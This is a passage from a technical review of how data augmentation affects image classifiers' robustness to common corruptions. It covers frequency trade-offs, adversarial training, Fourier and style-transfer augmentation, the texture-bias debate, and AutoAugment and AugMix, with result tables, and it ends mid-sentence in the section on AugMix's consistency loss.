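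These groups are approximate. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) counts snow as low-frequency on CIFAR-10-C. Fog isn't purely low-frequency. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) plots fog's energy on a logarithmic scale, which shows some energy at higher frequencies that is not visible on a linear scale.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five ResNet-50 networks that Yin and colleagues tested on 12 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, grouped as Zhang and colleagues did. One network was trained with Gaussian noise of random strength (σ up to 0.4) added to every picture. Two others were trained and tested with a filter that removed either the high frequencies or the very lowest ones. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image operations. The test pictures did not have ImageNet-C's usual JPEG compression, so the figures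 are not comparable with official ImageNet-C scores.

| Corruption | Main frequencies | Standard | Gaussian noise | High frequencies removed | Lowest frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Brightness | Low | 69.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 74.1 |
| Contrast | Low | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| Fog | Low | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
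| Defocus blur | Middle | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Frosted glass | Middle | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Zoom blur | Middle | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| Elastic transformation | Mixed | 56.4 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 52.6 | 58.5 |
| JPEG compression | Mixed | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 68.9 |
| Pixelation | Mixed | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 68.1 |
| Gaussian noise | High | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
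| Impulse noise | High | 42.1 | 67.9 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 58.3 |
| Shot noise | High | 42.9 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 38.4 | 58.5 |

Noise training improved performance by about 25 points on the three noise corruptions but reduced it by about 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast. Removing the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect, improving performance on fog and contrast and worsening it on noise and blur. This is the best evidence for the frequency explanation, because the filter changes only which frequencies the network receives.

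The other filter keeps about 4% of all frequencies and so removes roughly 96% of the energy of Gaussian noise, yet accuracy on noise rose by only 4 to 6 points. Relying on low frequencies can therefore explain only a small part of the 25-point gain from noise training. The rest presumably comes from learning to tolerate noise at the frequencies the network still uses.

Two later experiments also suggest that a preference for low frequencies is not enough for robustness. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a penalty on large weights pushed networks towards low frequencies, and they performed better on low-resolution pictures but worse under Gaussian noise. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tested a method that favours low frequencies more directly. It helped most with blur, but raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 68.3% to 68.6%.

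For adversarial training, the trade-off is clear only on small images. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy on shot noise from 67.7% to 82.8% and on frosted glass from 56.8% to 80.2%, but accuracy fell on fog from 90.0% to 72.6% and on contrast from 82.3% to 77.0%. In ImageNet-C results listed by Saikia and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from *The Many Faces of Robustness* did worse than a standard ResNet-50 on noise and every other corruption except frosted glass and pixelation, probably because its high error on clean images outweighed any benefit. The loss was still largest on fog, where its error was 118% of AlexNet's, compared with 66% for the standard network.

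### Attempts to repair fog and contrast

Noise training may fail on fog because it neglects low frequencies, but training on low-frequency noise made a CIFAR-10 network worse at recognising pictures in fog. Yin and colleagues trained the network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency stripes, as intended, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest.

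Their explanation is that low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content, so a network cannot learn to ignore them as it can high frequencies. Fog noise also differs from real fog because it matches the strength of each frequency but not how the frequencies combine into a haze.

A different low-frequency distortion, random changes of contrast, did help. After Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned a network with it, the network made fewer errors on images with fog, frost or altered brightness, and no more errors on clean images. The network also improved on some kinds of noise, which they had not expected, but got worse on blur.

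AutoAugment, a more varied augmentation, avoided most of the trade-off. It applies mixtures of operations that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those. AutoAugment improved performance on every corruption in the table except zoom blur. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy was 77% for the standard network, 83% with Gaussian noise and 86% with AutoAugment. With the standard network's mCE set to 100, Gaussian noise scored 98 and AutoAugment 64. Gaussian noise gained little on this measure because it multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on fog and 2.4 on contrast.

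Variety probably helps because a network facing many kinds of distortion can't handle them all by ignoring one range of frequencies. But AutoAugment also includes operations such as equalising, which spreads out a picture's tones, so some of its gain on contrast may come from training on changes similar to the test. Yin and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the corruptions they could apply except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog, where AutoAugment reached 94.6%.

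Saikia and colleagues used a separate network for each of the two frequency ranges, fine-tuning one on noise and blur and the other on contrast, and averaged their predictions. On 100 ImageNet classes, the pair's average error under corruption was 28.4%. The error was 29.0% when both networks trained on all three distortions and 39.1% when neither trained on any of them. Adding the distortions therefore reduced the error much more than dividing them by frequency did. A further penalty, which smoothed the output of the first network's first layer, reduced the error to 25.9%.

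### Adversarial training with very small changes

Weak adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10-C in Kireev and colleagues' experiments, but it involves the same trade-off. Their best version limited the total length of the change to a picture, rather than the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.6% to 83.4%. The table shows accuracy (%) on five CIFAR-10-C corruptions for different limits.

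| Corruption | No adversarial training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 82.0 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

Most corruptions move a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 1 to 13, far beyond the 0.1 limit. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest misclassified image further away also reduces errors under much larger random changes, as Ford and colleagues had argued for Gaussian noise. But accuracy on fog and contrast fell even at the smallest limit and kept falling as the limit rose.

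Another variant from Kireev and colleagues makes small adversarial changes to the signals inside the network as well as to the picture. It scored 84.1% overall on CIFAR-10-C but only 76.7% on fog. Adding it to AugMix and its consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for different versions of the same picture, raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6%. AdvProp normalises the internal signals from clean and adversarial pictures separately. It scored 82.9% overall and 88.2% on fog, almost the same fog accuracy as without adversarial training, but accuracy on contrast still fell to 68.6%.

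### Training on Fourier patterns

In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) used the striped patterns from heat maps as training distortions, adding them to the operations that AugMix mixes. Average error on CIFAR-10 test images with moderately strong stripes fell from 28% to 9%. On CIFAR-10-C it fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%, although adding four operations that resemble the test corruptions had not lowered it at all. On CIFAR-100-C, training with the patterns gave worse results than plain AugMix for the most severe contrast change and impulse noise. A network can therefore become robust to stripes of every frequency and still lose accuracy on a corruption that is mathematically a sum of them.

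Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, built a whole method from these patterns, called Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA). For each colour channel c of a training picture, it draws a frequency and direction at random to make a pattern U, and a strength σ from an exponential distribution, so that strong stripes are rare:

$$x^{a}_{c} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c + \sigma_c\,U_c\big), \qquad c\in\{\text{red},\text{green},\text{blue}\}$$

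The network classifies both this striped copy and an ordinary copy, and training minimises the average of the two losses. As in AdvProp, the striped copies have their own normalisation statistics, so they don't distort the statistics for ordinary copies.

With ResNet-50, AFA lowered mCE from 76.7 to 68.0 and raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 76.5%. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 46.2% on a benchmark whose corruptions account for a scene's three-dimensional shape, and from 36.2% to 38.1% on ImageNet-R. Treating striped pictures separately was essential on ImageNet. With the smaller ResNet-18, AFA lowered mCE from 84.7 to 81.0, but only to 84.4 when Vaish and colleagues treated striped pictures like any others.

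A follow-up paper, *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (Vaish, Meister and colleagues, 2025), applied AFA to networks that outline organs in MRI scans. It measured how much the networks' outlines overlapped with those drawn by experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On heart scans altered in 14 artificial ways, AFA raised the overlap from 0.801 to 0.850. On unaltered heart scans from other hospitals, AFA raised it only from 0.870 to 0.874, while MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, reached 0.880.

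### How well frequency predicts robustness

Frequency predicts the direction of the effect well at the extremes. Noise training consistently improves results on noise, and it worsens results on fog and contrast when every training picture is noisy. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. Rusak and colleagues left half of the pictures clean and found only a small loss on fog and none on contrast. Kireev and colleagues compared the two recipes on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy on fog was 88.5% for a standard network, 78.7% with half of the training pictures clean, and 71.5% with all of them noisy.

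Noise confined to patches seems to avoid the loss. Zhang and colleagues added it while training a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet, on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%, and accuracy on both fog and contrast rose by about 2 points. Defocus blur and snow became slightly worse. A network they trained on low-resolution pictures first and full-resolution ones later did better than a standard network on contrast and fog but worse on noise, the reverse of the usual trade-off.

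Frequency is a less reliable predictor for the remaining corruptions. Blur counts as relatively high-frequency because it changes fine detail, but it removes detail whereas noise adds it. In Yin and colleagues' table, noise training raised accuracy by 10 points on frosted glass blur and 3 on defocus blur, but did not improve it on zoom blur. Accuracy on JPEG-compressed images improved with noise training but fell sharply when the filter removed high frequencies. Brightness is as low-frequency as fog, yet noise training lowered accuracy on it by only 3 points.

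Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the idea on many CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures and augmentations. Accuracy was generally higher when the training distortions were closer in frequency to the test corruption. But none of the properties they measured, including several based on frequency, consistently predicted which networks would be robust, and the frequency measures explained little of the variation on high-frequency corruptions. Another approach compares distortions by their similarity in a network's feature space rather than by their frequencies.

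## Style transfer and the texture hypothesis

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting while leaving its objects recognisable. In 2018 researchers proposed training classifiers on repainted photographs because they thought standard networks relied too much on texture, such as fur or feathers, and too little on shape. This training reduces errors on corrupted images. Later experiments suggest that the improvement comes from the variety of the repainted images rather than from a greater reliance on shape.

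### How style transfer works

An early method by Leon Gatys and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a picture over and over until it matched the photograph in content and the painting in style. This could take minutes per picture. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, introduced a method that is nearly a thousand times faster, known as AdaIN. Its steps are:

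1. Pass the photograph and the painting through the first layers of VGG-19, a network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. For each picture this gives a stack of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position.
2. For each channel, calculate the mean and standard deviation over all positions, once for the photograph and once for the painting.
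3. Shift and rescale the photograph's channel so that its mean and standard deviation equal the painting's.
4. Pass the adjusted channels through a decoder, a second network trained to turn channels back into a picture.

If x is a channel of the photograph and y the same channel of the painting, step 3 is

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel responds to thick brushstrokes. Its responses average 2 in the photograph, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 in the painting, with a standard deviation of 3. A position where the photograph's response was 4, two standard deviations above the mean, now gets 10 + 2 × 3 = 16. The whole picture acquires strong brushstrokes, but the places that stood out in the photograph still stand out. The objects therefore stay where they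 were.

Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. They penalised it when the finished picture's channels differed from the adjusted ones, or when the means and standard deviations of the finished picture's channels differed from the painting's.

### Stylized-ImageNet and the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used AdaIN to make Stylized-ImageNet. They restyled every ImageNet picture once, using a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. Because two lemurs can get the textures of different paintings, texture no longer indicates the class, while the main outlines mostly survive.

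To check this, they used a network whose features each cover only 9 by 9 pixels, so it cannot combine distant parts of an object. Its top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 70.0%, which shows that small patches are often enough to classify those images. When they trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet, it scored 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The texture hypothesis is that standard networks classify objects mainly by local texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested it with 1,200 pictures whose shape and texture came from different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures with the method of Gatys and colleagues, which is slower than AdaIN, so that a network trained on AdaIN pictures could not benefit from having seen the same technique. A standard ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian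 elephant.

Ten volunteers also saw the pictures, each for a fraction of a second, and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The usual score is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two numbers count the answers that matched the picture's shape and those that matched its texture. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its score to 81%, so the architecture does not prevent a network from using shape.

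The score leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. In a similar test in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of pictures and the texture category for 48.4%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither.

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a shape bias makes networks more robust, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. Their own tests supported this. The network trained only on stylized pictures was more accurate than a standard network on almost every distortion, although it had not trained on any of them. The exception was blur, possibly because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network relied on sharp edges.

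### Results on ImageNet-C

For the main robustness result, Geirhos and colleagues merged ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet into one training set, twice the size of either. They trained a network pretrained on ImageNet on the merged set for 45 epochs, then fine-tuned a copy on ImageNet alone. The table gives their ResNet-50 results. The last four columns show the average error for each family of corruptions, and lower is better.

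| Training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 81 | 80 | 69 | 77 |
| Stylized only | 60.2 | 77.3 | 72 | 86 | 73 | 77 |
| Ordinary and stylized | 74.6 | 69.3 | 67 | 75 | 65 | 69 |
| Ordinary and stylized, then ordinary | 76.7 | 73.8 | 77 | 78 | 67 | 74 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich report the same fall in mCE, from 76.7 to 69.3. Training on the merged set reduced errors on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except zoom blur and brightness. Fine-tuning on ordinary images raised clean accuracy slightly above the baseline but undid about 60% of the reduction in mCE.

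In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues retrained the method from scratch with weaker stylization and reported an mCE of 73.3, against 80.6 for their own baseline. The 7.3-point improvement is almost the same as the original 7.4, but clean error rose more, from 23.9% to 27.2%. Adding stylized images to AugMix lowered its mCE from 68.4 to 64.9 and raised its clean error from 22.4% to 25.2%.

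In Rusak and colleagues' experiments, training with Gaussian noise at the right strength gave an mCE of 64, which is better than stylized training. Most of the difference comes from the three noise corruptions. On the other twelve, the average corruption error is about 70 with stylized training and 69 with Gaussian noise. Stylized training reduced errors slightly on fog and by 5 points on contrast, while noise training did not help with either. Style transfer changes broad areas of colour as well as fine detail, which may explain why stylized training avoids the usual loss of robustness to low-frequency corruptions.

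The network trained only on stylized pictures does not clearly support the shape explanation. It had a shape bias of 81%, yet its mCE was slightly worse than the standard network's. Its clean error was also much higher. Its corruption errors imply an average error of about 61% on corrupted images, the same as for the standard network, so corruption added 21 percentage points to its error and 37 to the standard network's. It is therefore more robust than the standard network only if robustness is measured by the increase in error rather than by the error on corrupted images.

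### Separating shape from stylization

Training on stylized images makes networks rely more on shape, but it also exposes them to a much wider variety of pictures. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, set out to separate these effects. They used a ResNet-18 with 20 ImageNet classes, which made it practical to train many versions.

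Their main tool was the edge map, a black-and-white drawing of a photograph's outlines that another network produces. It keeps the shape but has almost no texture. They also used edge maps repainted in the style of paintings, and equal blends of these with the original photographs. Most networks trained on one kind of altered picture for 75 passes, then on that kind together with ordinary photographs for 75 more. All of them had a clean accuracy of about 87%.

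The table shows how often each network chose the shape or texture category on 100 cue-conflict pictures, and its average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
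| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network but was less accurate on corrupted pictures. Repainting the edge maps raised accuracy by almost 10 points. The most robust network was trained on the blended pictures, which still contain the photographs' own textures. It gave fewer shape answers than any other network except the ordinary one.

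A second measure of reliance on shape agreed with the first. Mummadi and colleagues cut pictures into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape and keeps the texture. Accuracy on these pictures was 42% for the ordinary network, 36% after training on stylized photographs and 28% after training on edge maps. The lower figure for edge maps indicates that this network depended more on shape, but that again did not make it robust.

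They repeated parts of the experiment with other architectures and with 200 classes. On 200 classes, training on stylized photographs raised accuracy under corruption from 35.8% to 52.4%. Starting with edge maps produced more shape answers but only 47.7% accuracy. The blended pictures lost their narrow lead with the other architectures. They tied with stylized photographs on ResNet-50, at 78.1% and 78.2%, and were 2 points behind on the smaller MobileNetV2. Training on blended pictures still produced fewer shape answers each time.

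Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization works as a strong form of data augmentation and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

The comparisons are not perfectly matched. In the second stage, edge maps had only 1% of the weight of photographs in the training loss, because a larger weight lowered clean accuracy. The network that began with edge maps also trained on stylized photographs for only half as long as the one that used them throughout, which could explain some of its lower robustness. Even so, the results count against the claim that more shape bias brings more robustness, since the edge-map network kept its strong shape bias to the end and was no more robust for it. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that some reduction in the reliance on texture is necessary, because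 every network that clearly beat the ordinary one also gave more shape answers.

Mummadi and colleagues also froze all the filters in the ordinary network and trained only the numbers that rescale and shift each channel, using one corruption at a time. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. When they trained the same numbers on stylized pictures, shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. These results suggest that ordinary training already produces many features that survive corruption, but gives them little weight. The blur accuracy isn't a fair benchmark result, because the network trained on the distortion used in the test.

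*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) provides some further evidence that varied styles help, in this case for networks that label every pixel of a scene. Training on pictures repainted in a single style left a convolutional network about as robust to corruptions as training on the originals. Robustness increased when the researchers divided each picture into cells with different styles, up to 16 cells.

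### Where texture bias comes from

Ordinary augmentation also affects shape bias, as Hermann and colleagues showed with networks trained on ImageNet. The standard random crop may cover as little as 8% of an image. A crop that small often cuts off most of an object's outline but keeps plenty of its texture. Replacing random crops with center crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. Keeping random crops and adding Gaussian noise to half of the images raised the bias to 30.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only one point.

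Each row of the table shows the result of adding one more change to those in the rows above it. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings of the ImageNet classes. All figures are percentages.

| Change to training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
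| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Distortions on more pictures | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

A network can therefore come to prefer shape without stylized pictures. Hermann and colleagues emphasise that the networks with more shape bias did better on sketches, but most of that improvement came with colour distortion, which raised the shape bias by only 6 points. From the fourth row to the last, the shape bias rose from 36% to 62% and accuracy on sketches barely changed. The shape bias is a poor guide to how much a change in training will help, even on drawings, where shape should matter most.

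Architecture affected shape bias less than the training images did. Replacing convolution with attention, which weighs nearby positions according to their content, hardly changed it. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Standard networks also retain information about shape that they don't use in their classifications. A simple classifier applied to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet identified the shape category of cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time.

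Two later papers also found no general link between shape bias and robustness. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) extended the negative result on ImageNet-C to other kinds of tests. Its only consistent finding was that models with more shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), models with more shape bias usually did better on changes of style but worse on noise. The paper advises against increasing shape bias to improve robustness.

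The first half of the hypothesis, that standard networks rely mainly on texture, is also in dispute. Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when two disagree, but not how much it depends on either one. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. On everyday photographs, networks depended most on local shape, and modern training methods reduced this dependence considerably. Networks for satellite images depended strongly on texture. Suppression is imperfect, since some texture remains, but the two methods can both be right. A network may depend on small local outlines and still choose "elephant" when elephant skin covers a cat. The cue-conflict results do describe how ImageNet networks resolve such conflicts, and stylized training does improve robustness, but the evidence does not support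 the claim that the networks' preference for texture in these conflicts explains the improvement.

### Stylizing synthetic images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined style transfer with images from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise from random pixels. Generated images provide extra training data, but their textures often look slightly wrong. Siedel and colleagues reasoned that style transfer would replace the flawed textures and keep the shapes, which are usually good.

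Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Fill each training batch with a mixture of original and generated pictures, about half of each for the CIFAR datasets. The generated ones come from a stock of a million.
2. Repaint some of the pictures with AdaIN, using 1,000 paintings. The software chooses the pictures and paintings afresh in each pass, whereas Stylized-ImageNet contains one fixed version of every picture.
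3. Apply TrivialAugment, which chooses a simple operation such as rotation at random. For generated CIFAR pictures, apply it only to those that step 2 left alone.

Original pictures get the full style. For generated pictures, the software mixes the adjusted channels with the unadjusted ones, using a random share α of between 10% and 100% for the adjusted channels:

$$T(c,s,\alpha)=\mathcal{D}\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{E}(c)+\alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(\mathcal{E}(c),\mathcal{E}(s))\big)$$

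Here c is the picture, s the painting, ℰ the first layers of VGG-19 and 𝒟 the decoder.

Repainting generated pictures greatly increases their Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones in a network's feature space. For CIFAR-10, repainting all of them raised the distance from 2.5 to 52. But networks for CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, did best when Siedel and colleagues repainted 40 to 50% of the generated pictures. The distance is therefore a poor guide to how useful generated pictures are for training.

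The table shows accuracy (%) under corruption with each combination of the three components. TinyImageNet consists of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Generated pictures | Style transfer | TrivialAugment | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| No | Yes | No | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| Yes | No | No | 52.0 | 33.7 |
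| Yes | No | Yes | 67.1 | 45.6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 63.7 | 39.2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 71.6 | 48.0 |

Style transfer helped in every combination, but TrivialAugment helped more. Removing TrivialAugment from the full pipeline reduced performance by 8 to 9 points, while removing style transfer reduced it by 2 to 5. TrivialAugment normally includes brightness and contrast changes, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix because ImageNet-C tests them.

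The table gives little evidence that generated images and style transfer reinforce each other. Without TrivialAugment, style transfer added 13.4 points on CIFAR-100-C when all the images were original and 11.7 when some were generated. The corresponding gains on TinyImageNet-C were 10.2 and 5.5 points. The evidence for applying style transfer to generated images in particular comes from the search for the best settings, which favoured stylizing a larger share of the generated images than of the originals.

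Some other additions to the pipeline lowered accuracy on at least one of the three corruption benchmarks. Adding MixUp and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, lowered it on all three, by up to 2.7 points. A consistency loss raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on TinyImageNet-C, even though it tripled the number of pictures in training. Blanking out random rectangles and adding noise in patches raised accuracy on the two CIFAR benchmarks by 1.0 and 2.2 points but lowered it by 0.8 on TinyImageNet-C.

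With those two additions and 600 passes of training, a Wide ResNet scored 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% on corruptions chosen to be unlike the benchmark's. The previous best method, NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and blended pictures, scored 92.8% on CIFAR-10-C after equally long training. With 300 passes the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.4% and 92.35%. Siedel and colleagues also report the best of three runs, so the lead on CIFAR-10-C is small. The lead on CIFAR-100-C is larger, at 74.9% against 72.8%.

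The largest lead is on TinyImageNet-C, where Siedel and colleagues' method scored about 50% and NoisyMix 41%. But the generated pictures for TinyImageNet came from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which has many more photographs than TinyImageNet. These pictures raised clean accuracy from 62% to 73% without any other augmentation, so part of the lead probably reflects additional data. Siedel and colleagues did not train on full-size ImageNet, where style transfer would take more computation. On the small datasets, it made each pass take about 2.6 times as long.

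## AugMix and other mixtures of simple operations

AugMix applies short random sequences of simple operations, such as rotation or reducing the number of shades, to each training image and blends the results with the original. It reduced errors on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and, unlike most training on noise or stylized images, also lowered error on clean images. Later methods kept the blending but changed what goes into the mixture or how it is chosen.

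### AutoAugment and its operations

The operations come from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), whose automatic search used a pool of 16 operations, counting horizontal and vertical versions separately. The ranges in the table are for images 331 pixels wide.

| Operation | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | Slants the picture horizontally or vertically | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Translate | Shifts the picture horizontally or vertically | Up to 150 pixels either way |
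| Rotate | Turns the picture | Up to 30° either way |
| Autocontrast | Makes the darkest pixel black and the lightest white | – |
| Equalize | Spreads the tones evenly from dark to light | – |
| Invert | Turns the picture into a negative | – |
| Solarize | Inverts only the pixels above a brightness threshold | Threshold from 0 to 256 |
| Posterize | Stores each colour value with fewer bits, leaving fewer shades | 4 to 8 bits |
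| Contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness | Weakens or strengthens the property | 0.1 to 1.9, where 1 means no change |
| Cutout | Covers a random square with grey | Up to 60 pixels wide |
| Sample pairing | Adds a faint copy of another training picture but keeps the label | Weight up to 0.4 |

AutoAugment applies operations in pairs, and each operation in a pair has its own probability and strength. One of the pairs it found for ImageNet posterizes the picture with probability 0.4 and then rotates it with probability 0.6. A policy has five pairs, so there are about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies. A controller network proposes a policy, a small classifier trains with it, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures is the controller's reward. After about 15,000 proposals, Cubuk and colleagues merged the five best policies into one with 25 pairs. The software picks one of these pairs at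 random each time it uses a training picture.

The search took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, even though the small classifiers trained on only a few thousand images. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), which proposes a search that needs less compute, attributes the high GPU use to training thousands of models to convergence.

AutoAugment raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet had an error of 2.6% with the policy AutoAugment found and 3.1% with random policies. Training also included a fixed Cutout step, which gives 3.1% by itself. Cubuk and colleagues count the random result as an improvement because they compare it with the 3.9% error from cropping and flipping alone. Random operations seem to have done little for clean accuracy in this experiment, but they turned out to be much more useful against corruptions.

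### How AugMix alters a picture

AugMix needs no search. Hendrycks and colleagues took AutoAugment's operations but left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, because these may overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. For each training picture, the software then does the following:

1. Draw three weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares.
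2. For each of three chains, draw three operations, each with a random strength where it has one.
3. Keep the first operation, the first two or all three, with equal probability, and apply them in order to the original picture.
4. Multiply the pixel values from each chain by that chain's weight, and add the three results.
5. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blend the sum with the original picture, giving the original a weight of m.

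As a formula,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x), \qquad w\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\alpha,\alpha),\quad m\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

where x is the original picture. At the default setting, α = 1, every division into three weights is equally likely, and so is every value of m. On average, the original therefore contributes half of the final picture and each chain a sixth.

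Suppose that for a photograph of a dog the software draws the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m = 0.4. The first chain rotates, shears and shifts the photograph. The second only posterizes it to 4 bits. The third solarizes it with a threshold of 128 and then posterizes it to 4 bits. Consider one pixel, whose red value in the original is 200 on a scale from 0 to 255:

- The first chain moves a different part of the dog to this position, with a red value of, say, 120.
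- The second chain rounds 200 down to the nearest multiple of 16, which is 192.
- The third chain inverts 200 to 55 and then rounds it down to 48.

The weighted sum is 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 192 + 0.2 × 48 = 127.2. Blending it with the original gives 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 127.2, or about 156. In the full image, the dog stays recognisable in its original position, with a fainter, tilted copy over it and slightly wrong colours.

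The blending allows strong distortions without ruining the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that applying several operations in a row can quickly make a photograph look unrealistic. Averaging several short chains of operations with the original still gives a wide variety of pictures, but keeps them closer to the photograph.

### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two altered copies of every training picture, and the network classifies the original and both copies. Its training loss is

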